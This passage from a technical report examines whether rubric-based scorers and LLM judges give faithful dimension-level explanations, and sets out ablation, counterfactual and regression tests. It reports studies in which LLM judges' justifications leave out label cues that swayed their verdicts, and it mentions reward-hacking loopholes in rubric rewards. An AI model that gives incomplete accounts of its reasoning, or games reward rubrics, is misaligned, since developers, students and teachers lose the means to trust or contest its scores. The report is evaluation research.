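# Faithfulness of dimension-level explanations from rubric-based scoring models

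## What rubric-based scorers report and what faithfulness means

Rubric-based scoring means rating a text against a written list of qualities, such as grammar, organisation or use of evidence. Teachers have long graded this way, and language models now similarly score student essays, chatbot answers and the outputs of other models during training. Many of these models return an overall score and a rating for each quality, and readers tend to take the separate ratings as the reasons for the overall score. They may not be the actual reasons. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the score.

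### Rubrics and the models that apply them

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria with descriptions of what performance looks like at each level. The criteria are often weighted. Other papers call them traits or attributes, and this report uses "dimension" for all of these. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, while an analytic rubric has the grader score each dimension separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for large language models (LLMs), adds an atomic type, in which every item is a yes-or-no question. For HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 such items covering 5,000 conversations.

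Essay scorers are the oldest rubric-based scoring models. Developers typically fine-tune a pretrained language model on texts that people have already scored. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) built scorers of this type to rate classroom transcripts from 1 to 7 on the quality of the teacher's feedback. Such models are trained on ratings from people who read the rubric, but are never given the rubric itself. They output only a number, so any explanation has to come from somewhere else.

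An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives the rubric and the text in a prompt and writes its ratings in words and numbers. It needs no training on scored examples, and it can produce an explanation on request.

Reward models use the same kind of judgment to guide training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with higher rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an LLM wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question. The model in training then produced sixteen answers per question, and a small LLM judge used the rubric to assign each answer a reward.

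### What a report contains

Suppose that a scorer returns the following for a student essay, on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Dimension | Score |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 2 |
| Organisation | 4 |
| Evidence | 4 |
| **Overall** | **3** |

*Comment: grammar held the score down.*

The comment is consistent with the three ratings. They average 3.33, which rounds to 3, and a higher grammar rating would have raised the rounded average to 4. But a scorer that gave the essay a 3 because it was short, and then generated ratings to match, could produce exactly the same report.

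The dimension scores are the most basic form of explanation. They show how the essay rated on each quality but not how much each rating counted toward the overall score. Stated weights give this information. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, gave rubric items labelled "Essential" a weight of 1.0, "Important" 0.7, "Optional" 0.3 and "Pitfall" (an error to avoid) 0.9. The sample report has no stated weights, and a reader cannot recover them from the scores because equal weights, which give 3.33, and double weight on grammar, which gives exactly 3, both fit the overall score.

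Even a stated weight is hard to interpret without the formula that uses it. In both *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a negative weight marks a penalty, but the formulas differ. Suppose a rubric has one desired quality, weighted 1, and one fault, weighted −1, and a response shows neither. The response earns 0 under the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* but 0.5 under the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which gives credit for avoiding the fault.

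Written reasons are the form of explanation that most readers notice. Rao and Callison-Burch's software requires one for every verdict on every dimension, although they warn that LLM explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations and do not replace human review. A reason may explain the score for one dimension or the overall score. "Three sentences lack a verb" explains the grammar score, whereas "Grammar held the score down" explains the overall score and can be false even if the grammar score is sound.

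Finally, a scorer can cite passages. Bueno and colleagues gave LLMs a transcript with numbered sentences and asked for the ten that most influenced the rating. Readers can easily check that a cited passage exists and seems relevant, but this doesn't show whether it influenced the score.

### How scorers produce their explanations

Two scorers can arrive at the sample report by quite different routes. In one design, a model rates every dimension first and a fixed formula combines the ratings. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation:

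$$S = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is the score on dimension $j$, $w_j$ is its stated weight and $k$ is the number of dimensions. Gunjal and colleagues used yes-or-no scores, but the formula also works with graded ones. If the sample report came from this formula with equal weights, the comment is true by arithmetic, since raising grammar from 2 to 4 lifts the result from 3.33 to 4. This holds however the model produced the 2 for grammar, which might itself reflect a general impression of the essay.

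Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence on the total score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can separate good from bad correctly on every dimension but by different margins. If it scores good and bad at 0.9 and 0.1 on one dimension but at 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first dimension moves the total four times as much under the same weight.

In another design, the model gives the dimension scores and the overall score in a single response. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, study a judge that comments on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before picking the better of two summaries. LLMs generate text in order, so the earlier remarks can influence the later choice, but the model makes that choice itself and doesn't have to follow them. Tapwal and colleagues therefore also test a stricter protocol, in which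 the judge writes notes on each dimension, may not edit them, and must score from the notes alone.

Gunjal and colleagues took the opposite approach, which they call implicit aggregation. The judge sees the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, with no dimension scores. This version gave their strongest training results overall. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but harder to tune, so a score that a reader can break into parts may be somewhat less useful for training.

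The remaining design puts the score first and the reasons after it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked their judges to give the preferred response and then a short justification. A reason given after the choice cannot have shaped it, unless the model had already considered that reason in hidden reasoning. At best, the reason correctly describes how the model made its choice.

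*BatchEval* (2024) describes putting the analysis before the rating as typically the stronger order, but *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) compared the two orders with ChatGPT and found no significant difference. Both works are a few years old, and both examine the quality of the ratings rather than which order gives the more faithful explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

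*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. In the sample report, the comment is plausible if a teacher would accept it as a reason for a 3, and faithful if grammar actually lowered this scorer's overall score.

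Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Their example is a hypothetical system that highlights random words in the text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers. Testing faithfulness therefore requires changing the scorer or its input, such as by removing a stated reason and scoring again.

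They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will always misdescribe that process on some input, and a single counter-example proves very little. It is more practical to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to rely on for a given model and kind of text.

Marioriyad and colleagues showed that an LLM judge's justifications can be plausible without being faithful, because they can omit something that affected its choice. They gave six LLM judges pairs of answers with invented labels, for example that one answer dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but none of its justifications mentioned the dates. On creative writing, the change for Claude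 3 Haiku was 71 points, and its justifications didn't mention the labels either.

Qwen3-235B did mention the dates in 57% of its justifications on the factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. All six judges are older models, and newer ones may behave differently. Leaving out the label does not make every stated reason false, because a judge can respond to both clarity and a date, but the justifications were at least seriously incomplete.

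Faithfulness without plausibility is harder to document because people rarely try to produce unconvincing explanations. Bueno and colleagues' transcript scorers come close to providing an example. The researchers explained the scorers with SHAP, which assigns each sentence a share of the predicted score, and then deleted the ten sentences with the largest shares one by one. For the scorer based on the language model BERT large, each deletion lowered the predicted score by an average of 0.033 points, compared with 0.008 for random sentences of matched length. The effect is small on a scale of 1 to 7, but it shows that the scorer depended more on these sentences than on others.

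However, the sentences that SHAP selected look odd as reasons for a rating. The rubric dimension is the quality of the teacher's feedback, but about a quarter of the selected sentences across the fine-tuned scorers came from students. Students spoke 29% of all sentences in the test transcripts, so the selection hardly favoured the teacher. Some student remarks may matter as context for what the teacher did next. Bueno and colleagues did not check whether the selected sentences bear on the rubric, so their plausibility is unmeasured. Still, a teacher given these sentences as the grounds for a low rating could reasonably object.

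### Accuracy

Accuracy is the agreement between a scorer's ratings and human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, tested an LLM judge on university chemistry exams and found that it matched the human graders on 78.0% of 819 yes-or-no decisions, and on 80.7% when the prompt included five graded examples. Most evaluations of scorers report results like these, which cover only the scores. A correct score can come with an explanation that is unfaithful, unconvincing or both.

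The transcript study shows that a scorer's accuracy can be a poor guide to the faithfulness of its explanations. Two of its fine-tuned scorers, based on BERT large and DeBERTaV3 large, had nearly the same average error, 0.97 and 0.96 rating points. But deleting the sentences that SHAP selected changed the BERT scorer's ratings almost seven times as much as the DeBERTa scorer's. The LLM Qwen3-235B was far less accurate, with an average error of 1.67, but deleting the sentences it had cited produced the largest shift of any model in the study (0.039 per deletion). These comparisons are rough. The DeBERTa scorer gave almost every transcript a similar rating, so no deletion was likely to change its ratings much.

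Guessing the median rating every time also gives an average error of 0.96, so a scorer could match the best accuracy in the study without reading the transcript. No explanation that pointed to the teacher's words would be faithful to such a scorer. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human labels from tests of faithfulness because a wrong score also has causes, and a good explanation should report them.

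### Who relies on these explanations

A student who contests the grade in the sample report will argue about grammar. If the length of the essay produced the 3, even a successful argument about grammar may not change the grade. Bueno and colleagues similarly argue that teachers must be able to understand and challenge automated ratings of their work, and they cite the EU AI Act in support. An amending law has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

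Developers use dimension scores to find out what to fix. Rao and Callison-Burch used their software's scores and explanations to revise an AI agent's skills. A developer reading the sample report would work on grammar first, but the overall score would change little if grammar had not driven it.

In a training pipeline, often nobody reads the explanation, and the score is used directly to train the model. The reward therefore needs to depend on the dimensions as the rubric's author intended. Even an exact formula can fail to ensure this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that a response can make up for missing a critical item by satisfying easier ones. Under Gunjal and colleagues' weights, an Essential item is worth 1.0, an Important item 0.7 and an Optional item 0.3. If a rubric has one of each, a response that meets only the Essential item earns 1.0 out of 2.0, and so does a response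 that meets only the other two.

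## How ablation and counterfactual tests work

Ablation means removing one component, such as a dimension or a passage, and scoring again. A counterfactual edit changes a component and keeps the rest as constant as possible. Either way, the tester compares the new score with the old one, and the meaning of the difference depends on which component changed. It helps to write the scorer as a function:

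$$f(x, R) = (s_1, \ldots, s_k,\; y,\; e)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $R$ is the rubric, $s_j$ is the score on dimension $j$, $y$ is the overall score and $e$ stands for the written reasons. Fine-tuned essay scorers don't take the rubric as input, so $R$ is omitted for them.

### Three ways to produce the same report

In a dimensions-first scorer, the text and the rubric determine the dimension scores $s_j$, and these determine the overall score $y$. So $y$ can change only if at least one $s_j$ changes. Gunjal and colleagues' fixed formula guarantees that the dimension scores determine the overall score.

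An impression-driven scorer forms a general impression of the text, which determines both the dimension scores and the overall score. The two rise and fall together, but neither affects the other. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) note in *Inside the Scorer* that halo, the carry-over of an overall impression into the separate ratings, is well documented in the grading of writing. A model that shows halo may therefore be reproducing a habit of human graders.

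A score-first scorer produces $y$ first and then fills in dimension scores and reasons to match. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) studies explanations of this type. The models first answer from the text alone, then receive the text with their own answer and are asked to explain that answer.

The order of the output only partly distinguishes these structures. Dimension scores printed after $y$ are unlikely to have shaped it, but a model that prints them first may still be working from a general impression. Real scorers can also mix the structures, so that the overall score depends partly on the dimension scores and partly on something else. All three can produce the sample report from the previous section, so a tester has to intervene to tell them apart.

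### Four interventions

Let $y(x, R)$ be the overall score for a text and a rubric. Each intervention changes one thing and measures the difference in $y$.

| Intervention | Difference in the overall score | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Degrade or repair quality $j$ in the text, giving $x'$ | $y(x', R) - y(x, R)$ | Whether $y$ responds to that quality |
| Drop or alter dimension $j$ in the rubric, giving $R'$ | $y(x, R') - y(x, R)$ | Whether $y$ depends on what the rubric says about $j$ |
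| Force the score on dimension $j$ to a value $v$ | $y(x, R \mid do(s_j = v)) - y(x, R)$ | Whether $y$ depends on the dimension score itself |
| Delete a cited passage $r$ | $y(x \setminus r, R) - y(x, R)$ | Whether $y$ depends on that passage |

Text edits are the most direct way to test a claim about an essay. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, used eight edits. For example, they misspelled 30% of the words in half of the sentences, shuffled the sentences within paragraphs, and had GPT-4 Turbo correct all errors or simplify the language. They then averaged the per-essay score difference over the test set. If the scorer also returns dimension scores, the tester can record how each $s_j$ changes under the same edit.

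In a rubric edit, the tester keeps the essay fixed and deletes a dimension, rewrites its description or reduces it to a name. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares prompts that list only the dimension names and the scale with prompts that fully describe each score level. If a judge gives the same scores under both, it may be using its own concept of "organisation" instead of the rubric's definition.

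To force a dimension score, the tester writes the start of the response, for example "Grammar: 4", and lets the model continue. The notation $do(s_j = v)$ comes from research on causality and means that the tester sets $s_j$ to $v$, whatever the model would have written. This method works only if the dimension scores come before $y$ in the response.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, apply the same idea to models that write out their reasoning before answering. They place a flawed line of reasoning at the start of the model's own reasoning and let it go on. Their formula for causal influence is

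$$\kappa = \mathbb{1}[S(r_{\text{new}}) \neq S(r)] \;\lor\; \mathbb{1}[S(a') \neq S(a)]$$

where $S$ extracts the position that a piece of text takes, $r$ and $a$ are the original reasoning and answer, and $r_{\text{new}}$ and $a'$ are those that follow the inserted text. The formula gives 1 if either the later reasoning or the answer changes position. A test of dimension scores needs a stricter version that counts only changes in $y$, because a judge could easily adjust its remarks to suit the forced score and return the same overall score.

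Han and colleagues also keep only the cases in which the inserted reasoning opposes the model's original position, because a lack of change would otherwise be uninformative. Similarly, forcing the grammar score to 2 is uninformative if the scorer would have given a 2 anyway.

### Testing the sample report

The sample report gave grammar 2, organisation 4, evidence 4 and an overall score of 3, with the comment that grammar held the score down. Suppose that scorer A produced it with fixed weights:

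$$y = 0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 4 = 3$$

A tester corrects only the grammar in the essay. The grammar score rises from 2 to 4 and the overall score rises to 4, so the comment was right about scorer A.

Scorer B based the same report on a general impression, which grammar does not affect. After the same correction, its grammar score also rises to 4, because it can recognise good grammar. Its overall score stays at 3, so the comment was false. A tester who looked only at the grammar score would have seen no difference between the scorers.

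There is also an intermediate case. Scorer C works from a general impression too, but grammar errors spoil that impression. Correcting the essay raises its overall score to 4, just as it does for scorer A. Forcing the grammar score separates them:

| Test | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct the grammar in the essay | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Force the grammar score to 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

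Whether the comment is faithful to scorer C depends on whether "grammar" means the essay's grammar, which did lower the score, or the grammar rating, which was not used to calculate it. The distinction hardly matters to a student who wants to know what to improve, but it is important to a developer who plans to adjust the score by reweighting the grammar rating, because doing so would have no effect.

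Dropping grammar from the rubric is harder to interpret, even for scorer A. If the remaining weights are scaled up to add to 1, the overall score rises to 4, and grammar appears to have held the score down. If they stay at 0.25 each, the score falls to 2, because the one point that grammar contributed is gone. Both calculations are correct, so anyone reporting a rubric ablation needs to say what happened to the weights. When an LLM judge combines the dimensions in its own way, nobody knows whether it scales up the remaining weights or leaves them unchanged.

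### Selectivity and the noise floor

Selectivity is the degree to which a change aimed at one dimension moves that dimension's score more than the others. A simple version subtracts the average change in the other dimensions from the change in the target:

$$\text{selectivity}_j = |\Delta s_j| - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{i \neq j} |\Delta s_i|$$

If a grammar correction raises grammar by 2 points, organisation by 1 and evidence by 0, selectivity is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If it raises every dimension by 1 point, selectivity is 0, which is what halo would produce. High selectivity shows that the scorer distinguishes between the dimensions, but not that its dimension ratings affect the overall score. For example, Scorer B is perfectly selective, but its overall score does not depend on its grammar rating.

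A tester can also hold the essay fixed and vary the intervention. Huang and colleagues took essays with one degraded quality and pushed the model's internal activations in a direction associated with either that quality or a different one. If the dimensions work as separate controls, pushing in the grammar direction should raise the score of a grammar-degraded essay more than pushing in the vocabulary direction.

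*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores to test a system that explains the emotion or pain in a face by naming muscle movements. Sensitivity is the share of cases in which removing a relevant movement shifts the prediction in the expected direction. Invariance is the share in which removing an irrelevant movement changes the prediction by no more than a set tolerance. Testers need both scores because a system that reacts to every removal does well on sensitivity but badly on invariance.

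The noise floor is how much a score changes when nothing relevant has changed. A judge that samples its output at random may give the same essay a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. With random sampling switched off, rescoring usually gives the same result, but an irrelevant edit, such as replacing one name with another, can still change the score. A tester therefore needs to know the typical size of such changes before interpreting the effect of a test edit. This is especially important for averages of absolute changes, like the one in the selectivity formula, because they are above zero even if the scores differ only by chance.

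A good irrelevant edit is similar to the real one in size and kind. For example, Bueno and colleagues randomly deleted text of matched length, which is a useful comparison because losing any sentence might lower a score. In one check, Huang and colleagues used a random push of the same strength as the real ones, and it lowered scores by about 0.1 points on average. The real pushes raised scores, so Huang and colleagues would have underestimated their effect if they had compared them with zero instead of with the random push.

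### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard measures for cited passages come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. They apply to classifiers, which choose among categories and give each a probability. Let $m(x)_c$ be the probability that the model gives to its chosen category $c$, and let $r$ be the passages that it cites:

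$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_c - m(x \setminus r)_c$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_c - m(r)_c$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability for its chosen category when the cited passages are removed from the text. A high value means that the model relied on them. Sufficiency is the drop when only the cited passages are kept, so a value near zero is good because it means that they were enough to support the choice. For example, if the probability is 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without the cited passages and 0.85 on those passages alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05.

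Some explanation methods score the importance of each word instead of citing a specific passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also report the same measures for words ranked at random, as a baseline.

A rubric scorer returns a rating, so the tester replaces the probability with the overall score. Deleting a passage that the scorer cited as a strength should lower the score, but deleting one that it cited as a fault should raise it. Averaging results from the two kinds of deletion could therefore cancel real effects. Sufficiency is also an awkward measure for essays, because a scorer may well give three cited sentences on their own a low rating for length or organisation, even if they were the real reason for the original score.

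### Edits that an explanation must mention

The tests so far apply to dimension scores and cited passages. Written reasons need a different approach, because they can describe a text in words that do not appear in it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, insert a few words into the input and look for cases in which the prediction changes. If the inserted words changed the prediction, the new explanation should mention them. For a set of inserted words $W$, an edited text $x'$ and the explanation $e'$ that comes with the new prediction, the rule is

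$$\text{if } y(x') \neq y(x) \text{ and } W \cap e' = \emptyset, \text{ then } e' \text{ is unfaithful.}$$

In one of their examples, a model judges how a sentence describing a man in a black suit relates to "A tall person in a suit". It calls the pair neutral, meaning that neither sentence confirms or rules out the other. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changes the prediction to contradiction, but the model's explanation is that a man is not a tall person, with no mention of "blue". Marioriyad and colleagues' label swaps, described in the previous section, follow similar logic.

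Wang and Atanasova calculate a rate by dividing the number of unfaithful explanations by the number of edits that changed the prediction. Atanasova and colleagues also report unfaithful cases as a share of all test inputs, which gives a lower figure. In one of their settings, edits changed the prediction for 56.7% of inputs and 46.1% of the resulting explanations left out the edit, so about 26% of all inputs were unfaithful cases. Searching more words and positions finds more edits that change the prediction, so two rates are comparable only if the searches were similar.

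If inserting a sentence lowers a rubric scorer's overall score from 3 to 2, the scorer's reasons should mention that sentence. But rubric comments are usually general, and a comment about "spelling errors" may fairly cover a misspelled word without quoting it. Atanasova and colleagues used automatic word matching to find mentions, and when they checked 800 explanations by hand, they found no paraphrases it had missed. Someone testing essay feedback could not assume that word matching would find every mention, and would need to decide which comments count as mentioning which edits.

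A failure in this test is more informative than a pass, because an explanation that repeated the whole essay would mention every possible insertion and never fail. A failure is still not conclusive, because the inserted words might draw the model's attention to another part of the text, which then changes the prediction. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect it to be rare, and they argue that an explanation should point to the edit anyway. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points to the more basic difficulty that an LLM's actual reasoning process is usually unknown. Tests like this one can only compare the model's outputs with one another.

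Atanasova and colleagues propose a second test, which resembles sufficiency. They build a new input from the reasons in the explanation and check whether the model makes the same prediction. This requires explanations that are easy to turn into inputs, and a comment such as "three sentences lack a verb" does not contain enough information to rebuild an essay. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) avoids the problem by using the explanation itself as the input. The model answers a question from the explanation alone, then answers again after a minimal edit to the explanation that is meant to reverse the answer.

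### Causes that single edits miss

A test can find no effect even though the dimension matters. Suppose that a scorer sets the overall score to the lower of the grammar and organisation scores, and that an essay gets 2 on both:

$$y = \min(2, 2) = 2$$

Correcting only the grammar gives min(4, 2) = 2, so the overall score doesn't change. Improving only the organisation doesn't change it either. Doing both raises it to min(4, 4) = 4. A tester who made one edit at a time would conclude that neither dimension matters, although the overall score depends entirely on these two.

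Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why tests of this kind miss redundant causes. If two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it, removing one rock at a time suggests that neither broke it. Sometimes one cause keeps another inactive, and the second takes over only after the tester removes the first. Mueller writes about components inside neural networks but extends the point to any method with many simultaneous causes.

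One remedy is to change several things together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three dimensions have seven combinations, while a rubric of 20 items, the longest that Gunjal and colleagues used, has more than a million. Testing only pairs of those items would take 190 edits per essay and would catch the example above. As a compromise, Mueller suggests searches that add one component at a time.

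Another remedy is to damage strong essays as well as repair weak ones. If the tester takes an essay that scores 4 on both dimensions and lowers its grammar score to 2 by adding errors, the overall score falls from 4 to min(2, 4) = 2. This shows an effect of grammar that a tester who only repaired weak essays would miss.

Formulas like this are in real use. The pain score in Huynh and colleagues' study adds up several facial movements but counts only the stronger of two pairs:

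$$\text{PSPI} = \text{AU4} + \max(\text{AU6}, \text{AU7}) + \max(\text{AU9}, \text{AU10}) + \text{AU43}$$

If AU6 and AU7 are both at 3, removing either one leaves the total unchanged, so a model that followed the formula exactly would seem to use neither. It is unclear how often LLM judges behave this way. Mueller noted in 2024 that causes inside neural networks usually add up, so removing any one of them has some effect, and that nobody had yet shown fully redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model. Rubric writers can also create the problem deliberately, for instance with a rule that an essay cannot pass if it fails any dimension.

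Two dimensions interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, and redundancy is an extreme form of this. To measure the interaction between grammar and organisation, the tester scores four versions of an essay: the original, one with better grammar, one with better organisation and one with both.

$$\text{interaction} = y_{\text{both}} - y_{\text{grammar}} - y_{\text{organisation}} + y_{\text{original}}$$

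For the scorer that takes the lower score, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. For scorer A, with evidence held at 4 and the other two dimensions rising from 2 to 4, it is 4 − 3.5 − 3 + 2.5 = 0, because scorer A adds the dimension scores using fixed weights. If the interaction is large, no single number describes how much grammar matters to the scorer.

To find out whether correcting an essay's grammar raises its overall score, the tester needs to measure that effect directly. Mueller shows that it can't be inferred from two separate tests, one finding that the correction raises the grammar score and the other that forcing the grammar score up raises the overall score. For example, a boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking keeps the hiker alive, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, a grammar correction that also made the essay blander could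 raise one rating, lower another and leave the overall score unchanged.

### Impure edits, unnatural texts and coarse scales

Changing only one quality of a text is difficult. Huang and colleagues asked an LLM to damage one quality of each essay while keeping the others and the length roughly constant. In one case, the LLM was supposed to add spelling and punctuation errors, but it also removed the capital letters at the start of sentences, which a scorer might treat as a grammar problem. Two trained graders correctly named the intended quality for all 104 damaged essays. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, this proves that the intended damage is recognisable but not that nothing else changed. If an edit changes other qualities too, selectivity also becomes ambiguous, because scores on several dimensions may change for good reason.

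The usual remedy is to measure the other qualities before and after the edit. Wang and colleagues computed seven measures, including essay length, variety of vocabulary, sentence complexity and errors per word. For each, they divided the difference between the edited and original averages by the typical spread of the values to get Cohen's $d$. Error correction greatly reduced the number of errors and, as intended, barely changed the complexity of the language. Their simplified essays had also been corrected for errors, so the corrected essays are a fairer baseline than the students' originals. Comparing them with the originals would mix the effect of simpler language with the effect of fewer errors.

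Edits can also produce texts unlike those the scorer normally receives. An essay with shuffled sentences or a missing paragraph may get a low score because it is strange, regardless of what was deleted or moved. The 2023 paper *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* raised the comprehensiveness of one explanation method from 0.16 to 0.66 on one dataset by adding a procedure to the model, while the model's accuracy measure stayed at 58.2. A high comprehensiveness value is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

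Fluent rewrites reduce the problem. So does comparing each deletion with random deletions of the same length, which are equally strange. Researchers can also warn the model. The prompts in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* state that the paragraph may contain redacted words and allow the answer "unknown".

Forced scores can also be unnatural. If the tester writes "Grammar: 5" above an essay full of errors, a judge may detect the mismatch and disregard the number. That would not show that it ignores the ratings it generates itself. Han and colleagues handle a similar problem by checking whether the model explicitly identifies the flaw in the inserted reasoning before departing from that reasoning. They also found that closed models, whose developers restrict access to the reasoning, often treated inserted text as a message from the user. A moderate change, such as 2 to 3, is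 more believable, and the test works best on models where the tester can write directly into the response.

Finally, most rubrics use whole numbers, which can hide small effects. Suppose scorer A rounds its result. Raising the evidence score from 4 to 5 moves the overall score from 3 to 3.25 before rounding, but the reported score stays at 3. Evidence then seems to have no influence, even though it carries a quarter of the weight. Rounding can also exaggerate effects, since a tiny improvement near a boundary can add a whole point.

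If the model's probabilities are available, the tester can use the expected score. Huang and colleagues take the probability that the model assigns to each possible digit $d$ at the point where it would write its score, rescale these probabilities to add to 1, and compute

$$\text{expected score} = \sum_d d \times p(d)$$

Suppose a judge gives 3 a probability of 0.9 and 4 a probability of 0.1, and an edit changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The judge would most likely print 3 both times, but the expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.4. Wang and colleagues compute a similar average for scorers that sort essays into low, medium and high, counting these as 1, 3 and 5 and weighting them by their probabilities. If a model doesn't provide probabilities, the tester can score the same text many times with random sampling and average the results, though this takes more computation.

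## Statistical links between dimension scores and the overall score

Intervening on a scorer requires new texts and new model calls. An alternative is to use the scorer's existing ratings to measure how well its dimension scores predict its overall score. This requires no access to the model and gives each dimension a number that resembles a weight. But an impression-driven scorer can produce the same pattern, so the results need careful interpretation.

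### Regression and schematic adherence

The usual method is linear regression. The researcher collects many rated texts and finds the equation that best predicts the overall score $y$ from the dimension scores $s_1, \ldots, s_k$:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j s_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

Here $i$ numbers the texts, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\epsilon_i$ is the part of the overall score that the equation misses. Each $\beta_j$ is a fitted weight, which is a dimension's influence as estimated from past ratings and may differ from its stated weight. The fit of the equation is measured by

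$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted score and $\bar{y}$ is the average score. $R^2$ is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the equation does no better than guessing the average every time.

Scorer A from the previous section gave grammar a weight of 0.5 and the other two dimensions 0.25 each. With enough varied essays and no rounding, regression would recover those weights and return an $R^2$ of 1.

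A linear equation fits the scorer that takes the lower of the grammar and organisation scores less well. Suppose this scorer rates four essays, one for each combination of 2 and 4 on the two dimensions. Their overall scores are 2, 2, 2 and 4. The best linear equation predicts 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so $R^2$ is only 0.67, although the dimension scores completely determine the overall score. Adding a term for grammar multiplied by organisation raises $R^2$ to 1.

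Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, use both kinds of equation to measure what they call schematic adherence, the degree to which a judge's dimension scores account for its overall verdict. Their polynomial version adds squares and products to the linear one:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j s_{ij} + \sum_{j} \beta_{jj} s_{ij}^2 + \sum_{j<l} \beta_{jl} s_{ij} s_{il} + \epsilon_i$$

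With five dimensions, the polynomial equation has 5 linear terms, 5 squares and 10 products. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two $R^2$ values. In practice this is the polynomial value, because adding terms to an equation can't worsen its fit to the same data.

### Schematic adherence in four judges

Feuer and colleagues tested four LLM judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that ranks chatbots on 500 difficult user questions. For each question, the judge compares a chatbot's answer with one from a baseline model. It first gives separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict. All the verdicts use a five-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better.

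| Judge | Linear $R^2$ | Polynomial $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 |

The five dimension scores account for about three quarters of the variation in the overall verdict for GPT-4o-mini, but about a tenth for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Adding polynomial terms never raises the share explained by more than 0.037, so rules like "take the lower score" probably don't account for much of the unexplained variation. These judges are old, and the figures may not carry over to current models.

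Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow their assigned rubrics, and they warn that the final rankings hide this problem. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, and the same regression on those ratings gives an $R^2$ of 0.998. Combining verdicts over hundreds of questions removes most of the variation between questions and leaves mainly the differences between strong and weak chatbots, on which all the dimensions agree.

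The near-perfect fit may also simply reflect the small number of chatbots. Each set in the study has only 10 to 12, so if the regression used one set at a time, a polynomial with 20 terms could fit even random ratings exactly. The reported $R^2$ for the polynomial is 1.000. An $R^2$ for rankings therefore shows very little about how a judge reached its individual verdicts.

### Four tests of whether the parts make up the whole

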